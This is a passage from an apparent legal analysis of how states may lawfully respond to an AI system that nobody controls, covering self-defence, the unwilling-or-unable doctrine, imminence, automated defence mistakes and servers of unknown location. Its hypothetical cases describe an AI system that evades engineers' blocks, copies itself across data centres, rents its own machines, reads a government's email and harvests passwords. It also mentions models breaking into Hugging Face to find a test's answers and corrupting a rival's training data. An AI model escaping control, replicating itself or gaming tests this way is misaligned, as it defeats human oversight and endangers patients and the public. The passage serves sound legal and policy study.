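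That view helps the acting state less than it seems to. In the experts' example, a state carried out the spying operation and merely failed to foresee its effects. The experts did not require a hostile purpose, but they did not say that an armed attack needs no author. A test based on effects alone would also cover accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed millions of computers around the world, including some in hospitals, and governments treated it as an accident. Even if more people had died, it would not obviously have been an armed attack.

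A possible middle position is to judge the system by its behaviour. Unlike a flood, an AI system might select hospitals in one country and look for a new way in whenever engineers block the old one. Lawyers could then say that it is directing its operations at that country without having to decide whether it has intentions in the human sense. This approach would not help a victim state whose hospitals merely ran vulnerable software that the system was exploiting everywhere. It would also exclude a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because those models were looking for the answers to a test.

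The acting state would have a considerably stronger legal case if it could show that a person started the attack. A criminal who releases a system to black out the acting state's cities is still the attacker even if he later loses control of it, just as a group that lays a mine remains responsible after it has left. If a company loses control of a system during a test, no one is the attacker in that sense. The acting state may not know which of these happened. *The Geography of Cyber Conflict* (Deeks, 2013) notes that it is unclear whether a state must identify its attacker with certainty before responding.

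For now, the acting state could not safely assume that an undirected program can commit an armed attack. The purpose of Article 51 supports the view that it can, but the plea of necessity already exists for dangers that no one directs. The limits on that plea would mean little if a state could avoid them by calling every deadly malfunction an attack.

### The unwilling-or-unable doctrine

Even if the break-ins are an armed attack, the missile would land in a country that did not commit it. States that use force in such cases often rely on the *unwilling-or-unable doctrine*. In Deeks's account, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a non-state group must find out whether the country where the group operates is willing and able to stop the group. The victim may use force there only if that country is unwilling or unable, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate to end the threat.

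The doctrine is part of the requirement that self-defence be necessary, since force is unnecessary if the host state will deal with the threat itself. Deeks traces it to the law of neutrality, which governs countries that stay out of a war. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a state could pursue its defeated enemies into a neighbouring country if the neighbour let them recover there and prepare another attack. States later applied similar reasoning to armed groups. Deeks lists 39 cases over nearly two centuries in which a state used force on another state's territory, without its consent, against an attacker that was wholly or mainly someone other than the host state.

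Schmitt and Watts reach a similar result by balancing the victim state's right of self-defence with the host state's right to have its territory respected. They argue that the law should preserve as much of each right as possible. The victim may use force if the host cannot or will not end the attack, but it must warn the host first if feasible, and it may do no more than is needed to stop the attack.

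Deeks thought the doctrine too vague to restrain anyone, and drew more precise factors from past cases. The victim state should first seek the host state's consent or cooperation. If the host does not consent to foreign action, the victim should ask it to deal with the threat and give it reasonable time to do so. The victim must then fairly assess how much control the host has over the area, how capable the host's forces are, and whether the host's plan would work. The victim should also consider its past dealings with the host, such as whether the host has stopped earlier attacks or whether attacks keep coming from its territory.

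In her 2013 article, Deeks applied these factors to servers. She imagined Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, using servers in Turkey to corrupt the computers that direct Israel's air force, causing two Israeli jets to crash. In her view, Israel could disable the servers, by cyber or physical means, only if Turkey consented, or was unwilling or unable to stop the attack.

She saw several differences from the case of an ordinary armed group. Governments know far less about one another's cyber skills than about one another's tanks, and each may refuse to reveal its methods, so the host's capacity is hard to judge. But the victim usually learns almost at once whether the host's measures have worked, so it is reasonable to let the host try first unless the attack is too serious to risk a failed attempt. The host's plan should generally prevail if it is likely to succeed, even if the victim would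 rather keep the server running to gather intelligence about the attacker.

Deeks allows an exception to the duty to ask if the host is colluding with the attackers or might warn them. The United States did not tell Pakistan before it raided Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, because it feared a leak. If an AI system has no operator, the host has nobody to warn, so the exception would seldom apply. It might still apply if the system had broken into the host government's email and could read the request.

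### From Syria to the Caribbean

The campaign against Islamic State in Syria led many states to explain their position. In September 2014 the United States told the UN that Syria "cannot and will not" confront the group's safe havens effectively. The United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia and Turkey also relied on the doctrine. Belgium avoided the doctrine's usual wording and argued that Islamic State held territory over which Syria had no effective control. France, Denmark and Norway relied on Security Council resolutions. One of these, Resolution 2249 of November 2015, called on states to take "all necessary measures", in compliance with international law, in the area the group controlled, so it did not clearly authorise force.

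In *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* (2016), Deeks and Elena Chachko wrote that a growing number of states accepted the doctrine. They found that ten had expressly endorsed it: the eight that invoked it over Syria (seven Western states and Turkey), plus Israel and Russia. They counted Belgium, Iran and South Africa as implicit supporters. A larger group, including France, Egypt, India and Colombia, had used force without taking a clear position on the doctrine.

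Ten is a small share of the UN's 193 members, and Russia's support is doubtful. Russia used the argument in 2002 to justify bombing Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in September 2014 it told the Security Council that an operation against Islamic State needed either the consent of the governments concerned or the Council's approval.

States continued to use similar arguments in 2025. In May, India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and its foreign secretary said that Pakistan had taken no demonstrable step against terrorist infrastructure on its territory. Pakistan denied involvement in the killings. The legal site Just Security's index of articles on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine also includes the American campaign against drug cartels, which began in September with a strike on a boat that had left Venezuela. In his report to Congress on that strike,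 President Trump said that some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat.

The boat strike is weak evidence for the doctrine because the boat was at sea, not on another state's territory, and smuggling drugs is hard to describe as an armed attack. India did not use the doctrine's standard wording. But both cases show governments extending the argument well beyond groups like Islamic State, as critics had feared.

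### The case against the doctrine

Opponents of the doctrine argue that it has no place in existing international law, according to Blum and Goldberg's *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (2022). The central objection concerns sovereign equality, because the doctrine lets one government judge whether another is competent to run its own territory, and bomb that territory if it decides the other government is not. Nobody else has to verify the judgement beforehand. The host state may have done nothing wrong if it tried its best and failed.

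Syria made a similar argument in December 2015, telling the UN that Article 51 requires aggression by an armed force, a temporary response and respect for the Security Council's authority, and that Britain and other states had met none of these conditions. Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba also objected to the strikes. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 member states, has repeatedly said that Article 51 is restrictive and should not be rewritten or reinterpreted. The movement does not always name the doctrine, but its statements are hard to reconcile with it.

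Strong states also apply the doctrine selectively. The United States criticised Russia's bombing of Georgia in 2002, although American officials used the same test. Deeks suggests that the United States disagreed with how Russia had applied it, since American instructors were already training Georgian troops to deal with the problem. She may be right, but the episode shows how easily a powerful state can judge the state it wants to strike "unable" while finding that its partner has adequate control of its territory. Deeks also concedes that her factors are somewhat biased towards victim states, because she took them mainly from the explanations of states strong enough to use force abroad.

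International reactions to actual cases are mixed. Turkey attacked Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq for years without the Security Council condemning it. But when Colombia bombed a rebel camp just inside Ecuador in 2008 and killed the rebels' second-in-command, the Organization of American States condemned the attack, although Deeks regards the arguments for self-defence as standard.

The practice is also weak evidence of what states believe the law to be. Deeks wrote in 2012 that she had found no case in which a state clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation. *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015) describes a later scholarly work that stated that "state practice indicates" a condition of inability or unwillingness, citing only Deeks's article. The letters about Syria have since supplied some of the missing evidence,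 because governments wrote them to justify their operations legally. But they come from a small group of states, most of them allies.

Ruys (2019) argues in *Unable or Unwilling* that counting the doctrine's supporters partly misses the point. If states accept that a non-state group can commit an armed attack without any state's involvement, they have accepted that self-defence may affect a country that did no wrong. Under the law of responsibility, necessity and distress can also excuse an act against an innocent state. This reasoning answers the claim that the doctrine is logically incoherent, but not the complaint about who decides, and it does not apply if an armed attack must come from a state.

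Supporters also defend the doctrine by comparing it with the alternatives. Deeks considers a rule under which a victim could act only if the host had helped the attackers. She expects that states would ignore it, because no government will let its citizens die while a weak neighbour does its best to stop the attacks. She also rejects the opposite rule, under which a victim could strike wherever the attackers were, because it would lead to force even where the host could have managed the threat. The doctrine is therefore a plausible compromise, but it becomes law only when enough states accept it.

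### Should "unable" disappear?

AI could make the doctrine much broader. In a 2023 law journal note, *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, Terranova argues that armed groups will use AI in physical attacks, such as swarms of drones that find their own targets, and that the poorest countries will be least able to stop them. If inability alone opens a country to attack, those countries will lose much of their protection because they are poor. The present doctrine does not require the victim state to show that it could stop the attacks any better itself.

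Terranova therefore proposes to drop the word "unable". A victim could use force only if the host refused to act and also refused help that was likely to be effective. Terranova considers limiting the change to AI and other new technologies, but prefers a single rule for all threats because the doctrine is already confusing enough. Terranova also recommends regulating AI more closely, investing in defences against it, and encouraging victims to show that they are more capable than the host.

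The proposal is attractive because it makes the host's choices matter more than its resources. But there is a large exception, since the victim may take further action without the host's approval if it decides, after working with the host, that the help the host has accepted is not enough. The victim would then again be the only judge of whether a willing host is unable. The main practical change is that the victim must first make a serious offer of help, which Deeks's preference for cooperation already suggests.

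Terranova writes about groups that use AI as a weapon, not about AI systems that nobody directs, and largely leaves out cyberattacks because few have reached the threshold of an armed attack. The proposal could still apply to the worked case. If the host lacked specialists but was willing to let the acting state's engineers into the data centre, the acting state would have to send them instead of launching a missile.

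### The strike

The acting state can justify the strike as self-defence only if it succeeds on every disputed point. If an armed attack must come from a state, or at least from a person, the strike is unlawful however badly the host behaves. If neither is required, the result depends on how the host responds and on whether the acting state has other means of stopping the system.

A host state that is willing to help will very rarely be unable to. In Deeks's older cases, armed groups held mountains or jungle that the government could not reach. A commercial data centre is normally somewhere the police and the electricity company can reach. Even a government with no cyber specialists can disconnect the building, which would stop the AI system's machines as surely as a missile strike would. The host would be unable to act mainly if rebels held the area or its government had collapsed.

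A more likely difficulty is that the host offers less than the acting state wants. For example, it might block the rented machines' network traffic but refuse to cut the power to 40,000 customers. The host is not unwilling if a reasonable state would expect the block to work. If the block fails and the host refuses to do more, the doctrine's supporters would accept that it is now unwilling. If the host has not yet answered, the acting state must give it as much time as the danger allows.

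Even against an unwilling host, the strike must be necessary and proportionate. As under the plea of necessity, the acting state may not bomb the building if either remote act would end the break-ins. Deeks assumed, as a matter of policy, that a state would answer a cyberattack by cyber means, and expected physical force on another country's territory only in an extreme case. Self-defence also permits only destruction that would reduce the threat, so it would not permit the strike if the system had working copies elsewhere.

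The acting state's argument for the strike would therefore be strongest if, unlike in the worked case, an organised group were directing the AI system, people were dying, the data centre stood in territory that the host government did not control or refused to police, and both remote acts had failed. The United States and the other states that support the doctrine might then accept the strike as self-defence. Brazil would still call it unlawful unless the group's attack was attributable to a state.

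## How early may a state act against a fast-moving AI threat?

A state can have good reason to fear an armed attack and still act too early to claim self-defence. Discussion of how early is too early usually starts with the *Caroline*, an American steamboat. American sympathisers had been using it to supply rebels in Canada. On 29 December 1837, militia under Royal Navy command crossed into the United States, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Two people died, according to Wright's *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2017). Forcese's *Impasse* quotes a complaint that the authorities were "either unwilling or unable" to prevent aggression against Canada. States now say much the same of countries that shelter armed groups.

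The American secretary of state, John Forsyth, sent two notes in January 1838 asking Britain to explain the "outrage", according to *The case of Alexander McLeod*. The dispute resumed when New York prosecuted McLeod for murder over the raid. In April 1841 Forsyth's successor, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, Britain's envoy, accepted this standard in 1842 but said the raid had met it.

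The facts resemble the worked case because the danger came from private people in a country that had not attacked anyone. But the rebels had already taken up arms, so the raid is not a clear example of acting before an attack. Lawyers also disagree about how much of Webster's formula still applies under the UN Charter.

### Three claims about timing

On the strictest view, a state may use force only once an armed attack has begun, because Article 51 of the UN Charter applies "if an armed attack occurs". Michael Schmitt favours a wider right, but in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025) he cites Thomas Franck, a historian of the Charter, as saying that its negotiators deliberately excluded anticipatory self-defence. An attack can begin before it does any damage. Yoram Dinstein, who held the strict view, would still have let a state intercept an attack once its enemy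 was irrevocably committed to it.

*Anticipatory* self-defence means using force against an attack that has not begun but is imminent. O'Meara (2025) reports in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that many scholars accept it, but that state practice is inconclusive and most governments have taken no clear position. The African Union noted this uncertainty in its 2024 statement but did not resolve it.

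*Preventive* force is aimed at a capability that someone might use later. O'Meara reports that states and scholars reject it almost universally. Even governments with a broad view of self-defence disclaim it. Wright said it was "absolutely not" the British position that a state may use force to stop a threat from materialising in the first place.

### When is an attack imminent?

The oldest test is *closeness in time*. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) doubts that anticipatory self-defence is settled law. If it is, he says, the attack must be unavoidable and so near that the victim has no time for anything but force. An analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, describes a related test based on whether preparations have reached an advanced, observable stage.

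The Tallinn experts chose a more flexible test. Rule 73 of the manual allows self-defence if a cyber armed attack occurs or is imminent, and the commentary treats an attack as imminent when the victim is about to lose its *last window of opportunity* to defend itself effectively. Schmitt had proposed this test in 2003. In his version, the attacker must be able to attack and intend to, and the window must be about to close. If any of these conditions is missing, the action is preventive and unlawful.

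Australia adopted the test in Brandis (2017), *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*. George Brandis, then attorney general, pointed out that a devastating cyber operation might start in a split second, and asked whether a state had to wait for it. He also described a *logic bomb*, malicious code that activates when certain conditions occur. He thought it unwise to say in the abstract whether planting such code already makes an attack imminent if those conditions are likely and the harm is certain to follow.

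The third approach is a list of factors. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published it in 2012 as part of a set of principles on self-defence against non-state actors. His eighth principle considers:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- its likely scale and the damage it would do if nobody prevented it;
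- whether the state is likely to have later chances to act effectively with less collateral harm.

A state need not know where an attack will fall or what form it will take if it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that one is imminent. The United States endorsed this principle in 2016, and Britain and Australia followed in 2017. The list of factors for judging imminence is not exhaustive and assigns no weights, so two governments could apply it honestly to the same facts and disagree. Brandis combined the list with the last-window test, although that test sets conditions to be met rather than factors to be weighed.

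### Does the last window remove the limit?

The British speech immediately drew criticism. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* argued that Wright had failed to distinguish two very different meanings of imminence. The campaign group Rights Watch (UK) insisted in *Most significant shift in a generation* that a state may act only if it faces a specific attack in the foreseeable future.

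The argument resumed in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. In *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025), Kevin Jon Heller counted at most four states in favour of the test: the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and, judging by its letter to the Security Council, Israel. He also claimed that 120 states have explicitly rejected it, citing the Non-Aligned Movement. This slightly overstates the opposition, because the ministers' statement he quotes condemns pre-emptive attack but does not mention the last-window test. Even so, four states are far too few to change a customary rule unless the others accept the change.

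Heller's second objection is that the test is too flexible. In 2022 Schmitt called Russia's invasion of Ukraine preventive at best, and listed an actual capability to attack among the conditions for acting before an attack. In 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapon, Schmitt thought it reasonable to count Iran's likely acquisition of one in the near term. Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition must be. These questions would be even harder to answer for AI, because developers cannot reliably predict when a system will gain a dangerous ability.

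Schmitt concedes that the last-window approach reinterprets the law. In its defense, he argues that the drafters did not foresee weapons that can arrive without warning, and that states will stop following a rule they cannot live with. A reinterpretation must be in good faith, fit the purpose of the rule and not be manifestly absurd. But the government that wants to strike is the first to judge whether its reinterpretation meets those conditions, which worries his critics.

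Thomas Oakley goes further in Articles of War's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He reads the *Caroline* formula as a test of necessity in which imminence is only one factor. A state could use force only if it faced a threatened or actual armed attack (or something tantamount to one), had no practicable alternative, and had competent intelligence that force was needed now. If an enemy is about to make its weapons programme too difficult to attack, he thinks preventive self-defence has real legal weight. That is hard to reconcile with Webster's word "instant". Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense* adds that the International Court of Justice has consistently rejected such a broad view of necessity, including in the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases.

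### Three versions of the worked case

The imminence requirement in self-defence matters for the strike, and for the power cut if that counts as force. The targeted stop is very probably not a use of force, so the acting state would rely on the plea of necessity, which has a separate test of imminent peril. The analysis below assumes that a program can commit an armed attack, which many states would dispute, and that nothing short of force would work.

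In the first version, *the AI system is already inside the hospital networks*. If it is shutting down ventilators, the attack has begun and the state need not show imminence. If it has damaged nothing yet, much depends on O'Meara's distinction between preparing access for possible future use and committing to an attack. Break-ins often come long before their effects, and an intruder may only be stealing files. Evidence that the same system entered other hospitals and disabled them hours later would satisfy the last-window test and most of Bethlehem's factors, and might also satisfy the test of closeness in time.

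In the second, *the system has copied itself to other data centres and is preparing*. It is collecting passwords and scanning power-grid controls but has not entered them. Investigators can reach all its copies today but may lose track of them tomorrow. That risk is the strongest argument for acting under the last-window test, but it shows only that the window is closing, and the state must also show that an attack is coming. Schmitt's condition of intent is hard to apply because nobody has decided to attack. The system's behaviour is the nearest substitute for intent, but scanning the controls is ambiguous evidence of a coming attack.

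In the third case, *the acting state expects a rival's project to yield a dangerous system next year*. The rival does not yet have the capability and has not decided to attack. The acting state may fear that the rival will lose control of the system, in which case the rival does not intend an attack. A government could try to use Schmitt's argument about near-term acquisition, but he applied it to a nuclear programme whose product is a weapon. Oakley's approach would also require a threatened attack or its equivalent, and developing a powerful general-purpose system is not by itself either of these.

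| Test | Inside the hospital networks | Copied and preparing | Rival project, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack must have begun | Met once serious harm starts; earlier, disputed | Not met | Not met |
| Closeness in time | Met if grave harm is unavoidable and very near | Probably not met | Not met |
| Last window of opportunity | Met if evidence shows the system will do grave harm | Arguable; a closing window is not enough | Not met, except on a very loose reading |
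| Bethlehem factors | Probably met | Arguable | Not met |

A government may also learn of the danger too late for any of these tests to help. Hayward (2017), in *Evaluating the “Imminence” of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*, concluded that the cyber attacks most likely to count as armed attacks are also the most likely to be detected beforehand. O’Meara is less optimistic because victims often notice only the effects. The incidents of 2026 fit O’Meara’s account better, but they do not refute Hayward’s because none came close to an armed attack.

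### Sabotaging a rival's AI development

Corn and Jensen considered a case close to the third version, in which the United States wants to slow China's AI development by corrupting the data used to train Chinese systems. In their summary on the Lieber Institute's site, they conclude that developing AI is extremely unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so self-defence is unavailable. In most cases, developing AI is not a prohibited intervention either, so it would not justify countermeasures.

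Corn and Jensen therefore look at operations below the force threshold, which need no excuse. If corrupting data is not a use of force, the dispute over imminence no longer matters. The operation must still avoid coercion, which they think depends on whether the United States intends to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected choice. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself and compare it to espionage, but they do not advocate such operations.

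Their conclusion depends on a narrow view of sovereignty. France and the African Union would regard the intrusion as unlawful as soon as it reached the Chinese network. The coercion problem is also more serious than it first appears, because the sabotage would aim to stop a government from pursuing an industrial policy it is free to choose. Corn and Jensen mention peacetime sabotage such as Germany's destruction of war supplies in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. Such episodes do not show that states claim a legal right to commit sabotage in peacetime.

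Secretly corrupting the training of a system that a state fears will be dangerous also carries a practical risk, because it could make the system less predictable without stopping it. An American commission warned that small manipulations of data can change how AI systems behave in consequential ways. The MAIM proposal for mutual sabotage is subject to the same legal limits.

### What must a state know when it has only minutes?

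The acting state must know enough to conclude that an armed attack is under way or imminent, that it has found the right machines, and that only force will stop them. Britain and Australia both require states to make this assessment in good faith and on sound evidence. O'Meara also insists that the state positively identify the attacker, because it must direct defensive force at whoever is responsible. If no person controls the system, this requirement can at most mean identifying the machines, which may be hard because attackers can disguise where their traffic comes from.

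Schmitt would tolerate more uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities and intentions if inaction could be catastrophic. This makes sense when the state knows what the weapon can do and is unsure only about when it will arrive. It is risky for AI, where the most alarming predictions are often the most speculative, because a government could make up for weak evidence by describing a worse disaster.

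A state with minutes to decide will probably use AI to interpret the evidence. Roscini sees some advantages in this, since software can compare large amounts of data quickly and may help officials find a response short of force. Because a state must use the information reasonably available to it, having such tools could raise the standard of care it must meet.

But he doubts that programmers can write code to judge whether an alternative is reasonable. Armed attacks have been relatively rare since 1945 and vary greatly, so there is little suitable data to learn from. A warning system might misclassify odd network activity as an attack, or an adversary might feed it false signals. Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected members of armed groups, reportedly produced false positives in 10 percent of cases during testing. People also tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, especially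 when they have no time to check it.

A system's report that an attack is 90 percent likely is therefore not enough. Roscini wants the system at least to give its reasons. In the worked case, officials would need to see the machines' addresses, the commands those machines had sent and the hospital equipment affected. They should also be able to stop an automated response if the host's engineers intervene first.

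Roscini rejects the argument by Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard that better prediction might justify a wider concept of imminence. A forecast that a hostile leader will eventually attack is a probability, and human politics has far more variables than chess. Even a perfect forecast would not make force necessary today, because a long warning gives the state more time to try every alternative.

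### If the state was wrong

Suppose an automated defence system flags suspicious traffic as an attack and cuts the power to the data centre ninety seconds later, but the traffic was a routine backup. Neither the Charter nor the Articles on State Responsibility specify whether an honest mistake makes the use of force unlawful.

On a strict reading of Article 51, a state that uses force in the mistaken belief that it is under attack breaks the law, because the article requires an armed attack and there was none. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice called the necessity requirement "strict and objective" and left no room for discretion. But after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible for a mistake of fact. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil and others seemed to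 agree. Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts honest and objectively reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions that satisfy Webster's formula. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 likewise judges a state's decision by the information it had at the time.

Under the lenient view, a reasonable mistake can excuse a use of force, although it does not excuse a countermeasure. It would be strange for the law to be more forgiving of force. Limiting the excuse to genuine split-second decisions reduces this problem but does not remove it.

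If reasonableness is the standard, it should apply to the automated system's whole life, not only the last ninety seconds. The acting state would have to show that it had used sound training data, tested the system under realistic conditions and protected it against tampering. A stricter standard, an "abundance of caution", would also require very high confidence levels, attempts by friendly hackers to deceive the system, and trials against other automated systems. A state that skipped these checks could not easily blame a third party who had fed its system false data, because a state cannot plead force majeure if it assumed the risk.

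A state that acts on an unreasonable mistake has used force unlawfully and owes full reparation. If the mistake was reasonable, the state may have committed no wrong, but whether it must still pay for the damage is disputed. In either case, it must stop as soon as it learns the truth. It should also tell the host state at once and share the technical records, because a host that believes the action was a mistake has much less reason to think it must defend itself.

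## What if nobody knows which country the servers are in?

Consent, countermeasures and self-defence all depend on the acting state knowing which country the servers are in. But investigators can sometimes reach a machine, read its files and send it commands without knowing where it is. This is called *loss of location*, and an AI system that rents its own machines and copies itself could make it common.

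### How a location gets lost

A machine's internet address normally gives a fair idea of where it is, because registries record which company holds the address. Anonymising networks such as Tor hide that address. Tor passes traffic through a chain of relays, each of which has the addresses of only the machines directly before and after it, so a hospital under attack sees only the last relay's address. A server can also receive visitors through Tor, so that anyone can reach it without seeing its real address. Investigators who obtain its password or find a flaw in its software can take control of it through Tor without first learning where it is.

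Ordinary business arrangements can have a similar effect. A data-centre company may rent machines to a reseller, which rents them to a second reseller, which sells to a customer it has never met. Each firm knows only the next one in the chain, and they may all be in different countries. Large cloud providers also spread data across regions. The Council of Europe's *Criminal justice access to data in the cloud* (2016), a report by experts on the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, describes a provider that has its headquarters in one country, applies the law of a second and stores data in a third. The provider may also copy or move the data, and may not easily know where they are.

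An AI system could also move faster than investigators can trace it. If tracing a machine took two days and the system moved to a new provider every six hours, investigators would only ever learn where it used to be.

### The Lotus rule

The rule that makes this a legal problem comes from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The court rejected France's objection and let states apply their laws quite freely to events abroad. But it added that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

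The acting state may therefore make it a crime to break into its hospitals from anywhere in the world, and may try a hacker who later arrives at one of its airports, but it may not send its police abroad to arrest him. Sending them would be an exercise of what lawyers call *enforcement jurisdiction*. Under Rule 11 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state may exercise this power abroad only with the other government's consent or under specific authority in international law. *Data Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, considers the manual's rules on jurisdiction fairly straightforward restatements of existing law, but criticises its approach to deciding where data are located.

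Police normally seek permission through *mutual legal assistance*, a formal request from one country's authorities to another's. In 2014 the experts on the Budapest Convention found that replies typically took six to 24 months and that investigators abandoned many requests. That is far too slow when an AI system is attacking hospitals. If nobody knows which country the servers are in, police also don't know which government to ask.

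### What the cybercrime treaties offer

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention lets investigators obtain data without mutual legal assistance, but only if they know where the data is or anyone can read it. The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note # 3* (2014), which records the parties' common understanding of Article 32, says the article's permission to access private data with consent does not apply if investigators are unsure where the data are. But the convention doesn't forbid access in that situation. Its drafters could not agree on a full set of rules, partly because they had little experience of such cases, and left everything outside Article 32 "neither authorised nor precluded". A government that doesn't know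 where the data are must therefore judge for itself whether its search is legal.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* addresses evidence held in "foreign, multiple, shifting or unknown jurisdictions". It provides ways to obtain domain registration records, subscriber details, traffic data and, in emergencies, stored data. This information could help the acting state find out who rented the machines and where they are. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force and had four by June 2026, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia.

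The United Nations adopted a separate convention against cybercrime in December 2024. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 states had signed it by 4 December 2026, but only three of the 40 needed for it to take effect had ratified it. The United States has not signed. Even if the convention took effect, it would not authorise a disabling operation, because Article 5 denies members any right to perform official functions on one another's territory. The three states that have ratified it, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have all opted out of the clause that would let the International Court of Justice hear disputes, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

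### How national laws deal with it

Some governments have rules for their own investigators when a computer's location is unknown. An American judge could traditionally issue search warrants only for places in the judge's own district, with a few exceptions, so it was hard to get a warrant for a computer that might be anywhere. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules has let a judge authorise a remote search if someone has used technical means to conceal the location, as *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) explains. The change settled which American judge agents could ask, but it gave them no authority over a computer that turns out to be abroad.

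An earlier and much bolder Dutch proposal, from 2012, would have let police with a court warrant search computers and destroy data on them, including in other countries. If police could not determine the computers' location, they would not have needed to ask another state for help, according to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch proposal to search and destroy foreign computers* (2012). A 2013 bill would have let police disable computers abroad. Its main target was botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Dutch police soon be stalking cybercriminals on your computer?*

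The Dutch law that took effect on 1 March 2019 lets police secretly enter a suspect's computer, but only for serious offences and with an investigating judge's written authorisation (Law & More, *Computer Crime III Act*). The government told parliament that police could act if they could not reasonably establish the computer's location, but had to seek legal assistance once they knew the country. This is a sensible rule for Dutch police, but it does not bind the country where the machine is. A government that claims this power will also find it hard to object when others use it on machines in its own territory.

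### Ghappour against Kerr and Murphy

In 2017 American scholars argued in the Stanford Law Review over whether investigators break international law when they plant software on a suspect's computer to make it reveal its real address. The FBI calls such software a *network investigative technique*.

Ghappour, in *Searching Places Unknown*, called the practice a "looming flashpoint between criminal procedure and international law". Investigators who do not know where the computers are will inevitably search some abroad. Ghappour warned that this could offend other governments, violate the ban on enforcing law abroad without consent and expose American agents to prosecution. Russia charged FBI agents in 2002 after they used a suspect's password to enter his account on a Russian server. Ghappour also thought that American law gave ordinary investigators too much discretion.

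Kerr and Murphy, in *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web*, replied that other governments mostly welcome these searches. Their main example was Playpen, a child abuse website on Tor with more than 100,000 accounts. The FBI's software searched over a thousand computers in many countries and led to hundreds of arrests. Kerr and Murphy knew of no government that had objected. Australian police also hacked the computers of visitors to a similar site, some of them in the United States, and American prosecutors used the results to bring charges.

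Their legal argument is that the consent rule applies only when there is a government to ask. When a suspect hides his location, investigators cannot ask, and they use the software to find out whose consent they need. If the rule still applied, no country could lawfully carry out the search, even if every country wanted it. They also cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0, whose experts found that international law does not address this kind of situation "with clarity".

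Privacy International, a campaign group, took Ghappour's side in a brief about the Playpen searches, arguing that well-established law requires the consent of the affected states.

Kerr and Murphy are persuasive about searches that only reveal a location, but their evidence is limited. A government's silence counts towards customary law only if the government was in a position to react, and many may not have known that the FBI had searched computers on their territory. The searches also concerned child abuse, which is a serious crime almost everywhere, and Kerr and Murphy themselves expect much more opposition to hacking over conduct that is legal in some of the countries concerned. Hardly any government would defend attacks on hospitals either, so the acting state could probably expect similar tolerance if it planted software on the AI system's machines to learn where they were.

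### Copying evidence and stopping a machine

This tolerance is harder to extend to a shutdown. Kerr and Murphy defend the search as a step towards asking for consent, but a state that shuts the machine down has already done what it needed consent for.

The written rules make a similar distinction. The Budapest Convention's Article 32 and the Second Protocol cover obtaining data, and Rule 41 covers searching, seizing and copying it. The Dutch statute has both a hacking power and a power to make content inaccessible, and Simmons & Simmons' *Pioneering Dutch Computer Crime Act III entered into force* lists the two separately. A prosecutor with a warrant to copy an AI system's logs would therefore need further domestic authority to shut the system down.

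However, copying is not always the safer act under international law. Because it leaves the machine working, states that judge sovereignty by effects may see no damage. But gathering evidence for a trial is plainly police work, whereas an agency that only pauses the machine to protect patients can argue that it is not enforcing its law at all. That argument may fail, because the Lotus judgment refers to state power "in any form".

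Investigators also have a practical reason to copy a machine's data before disabling it. If they switch it off before finding its address, they may never learn which country it was in. The logs may also be their only proof that they stopped the right machine.

### Does honest ignorance help?

When officials don't know which country a server is in, they usually know that it is probably abroad and proceed anyway. This differs from an honest mistake, in which an official believes the server is in their own country and doesn't realize that the operation crosses a border.

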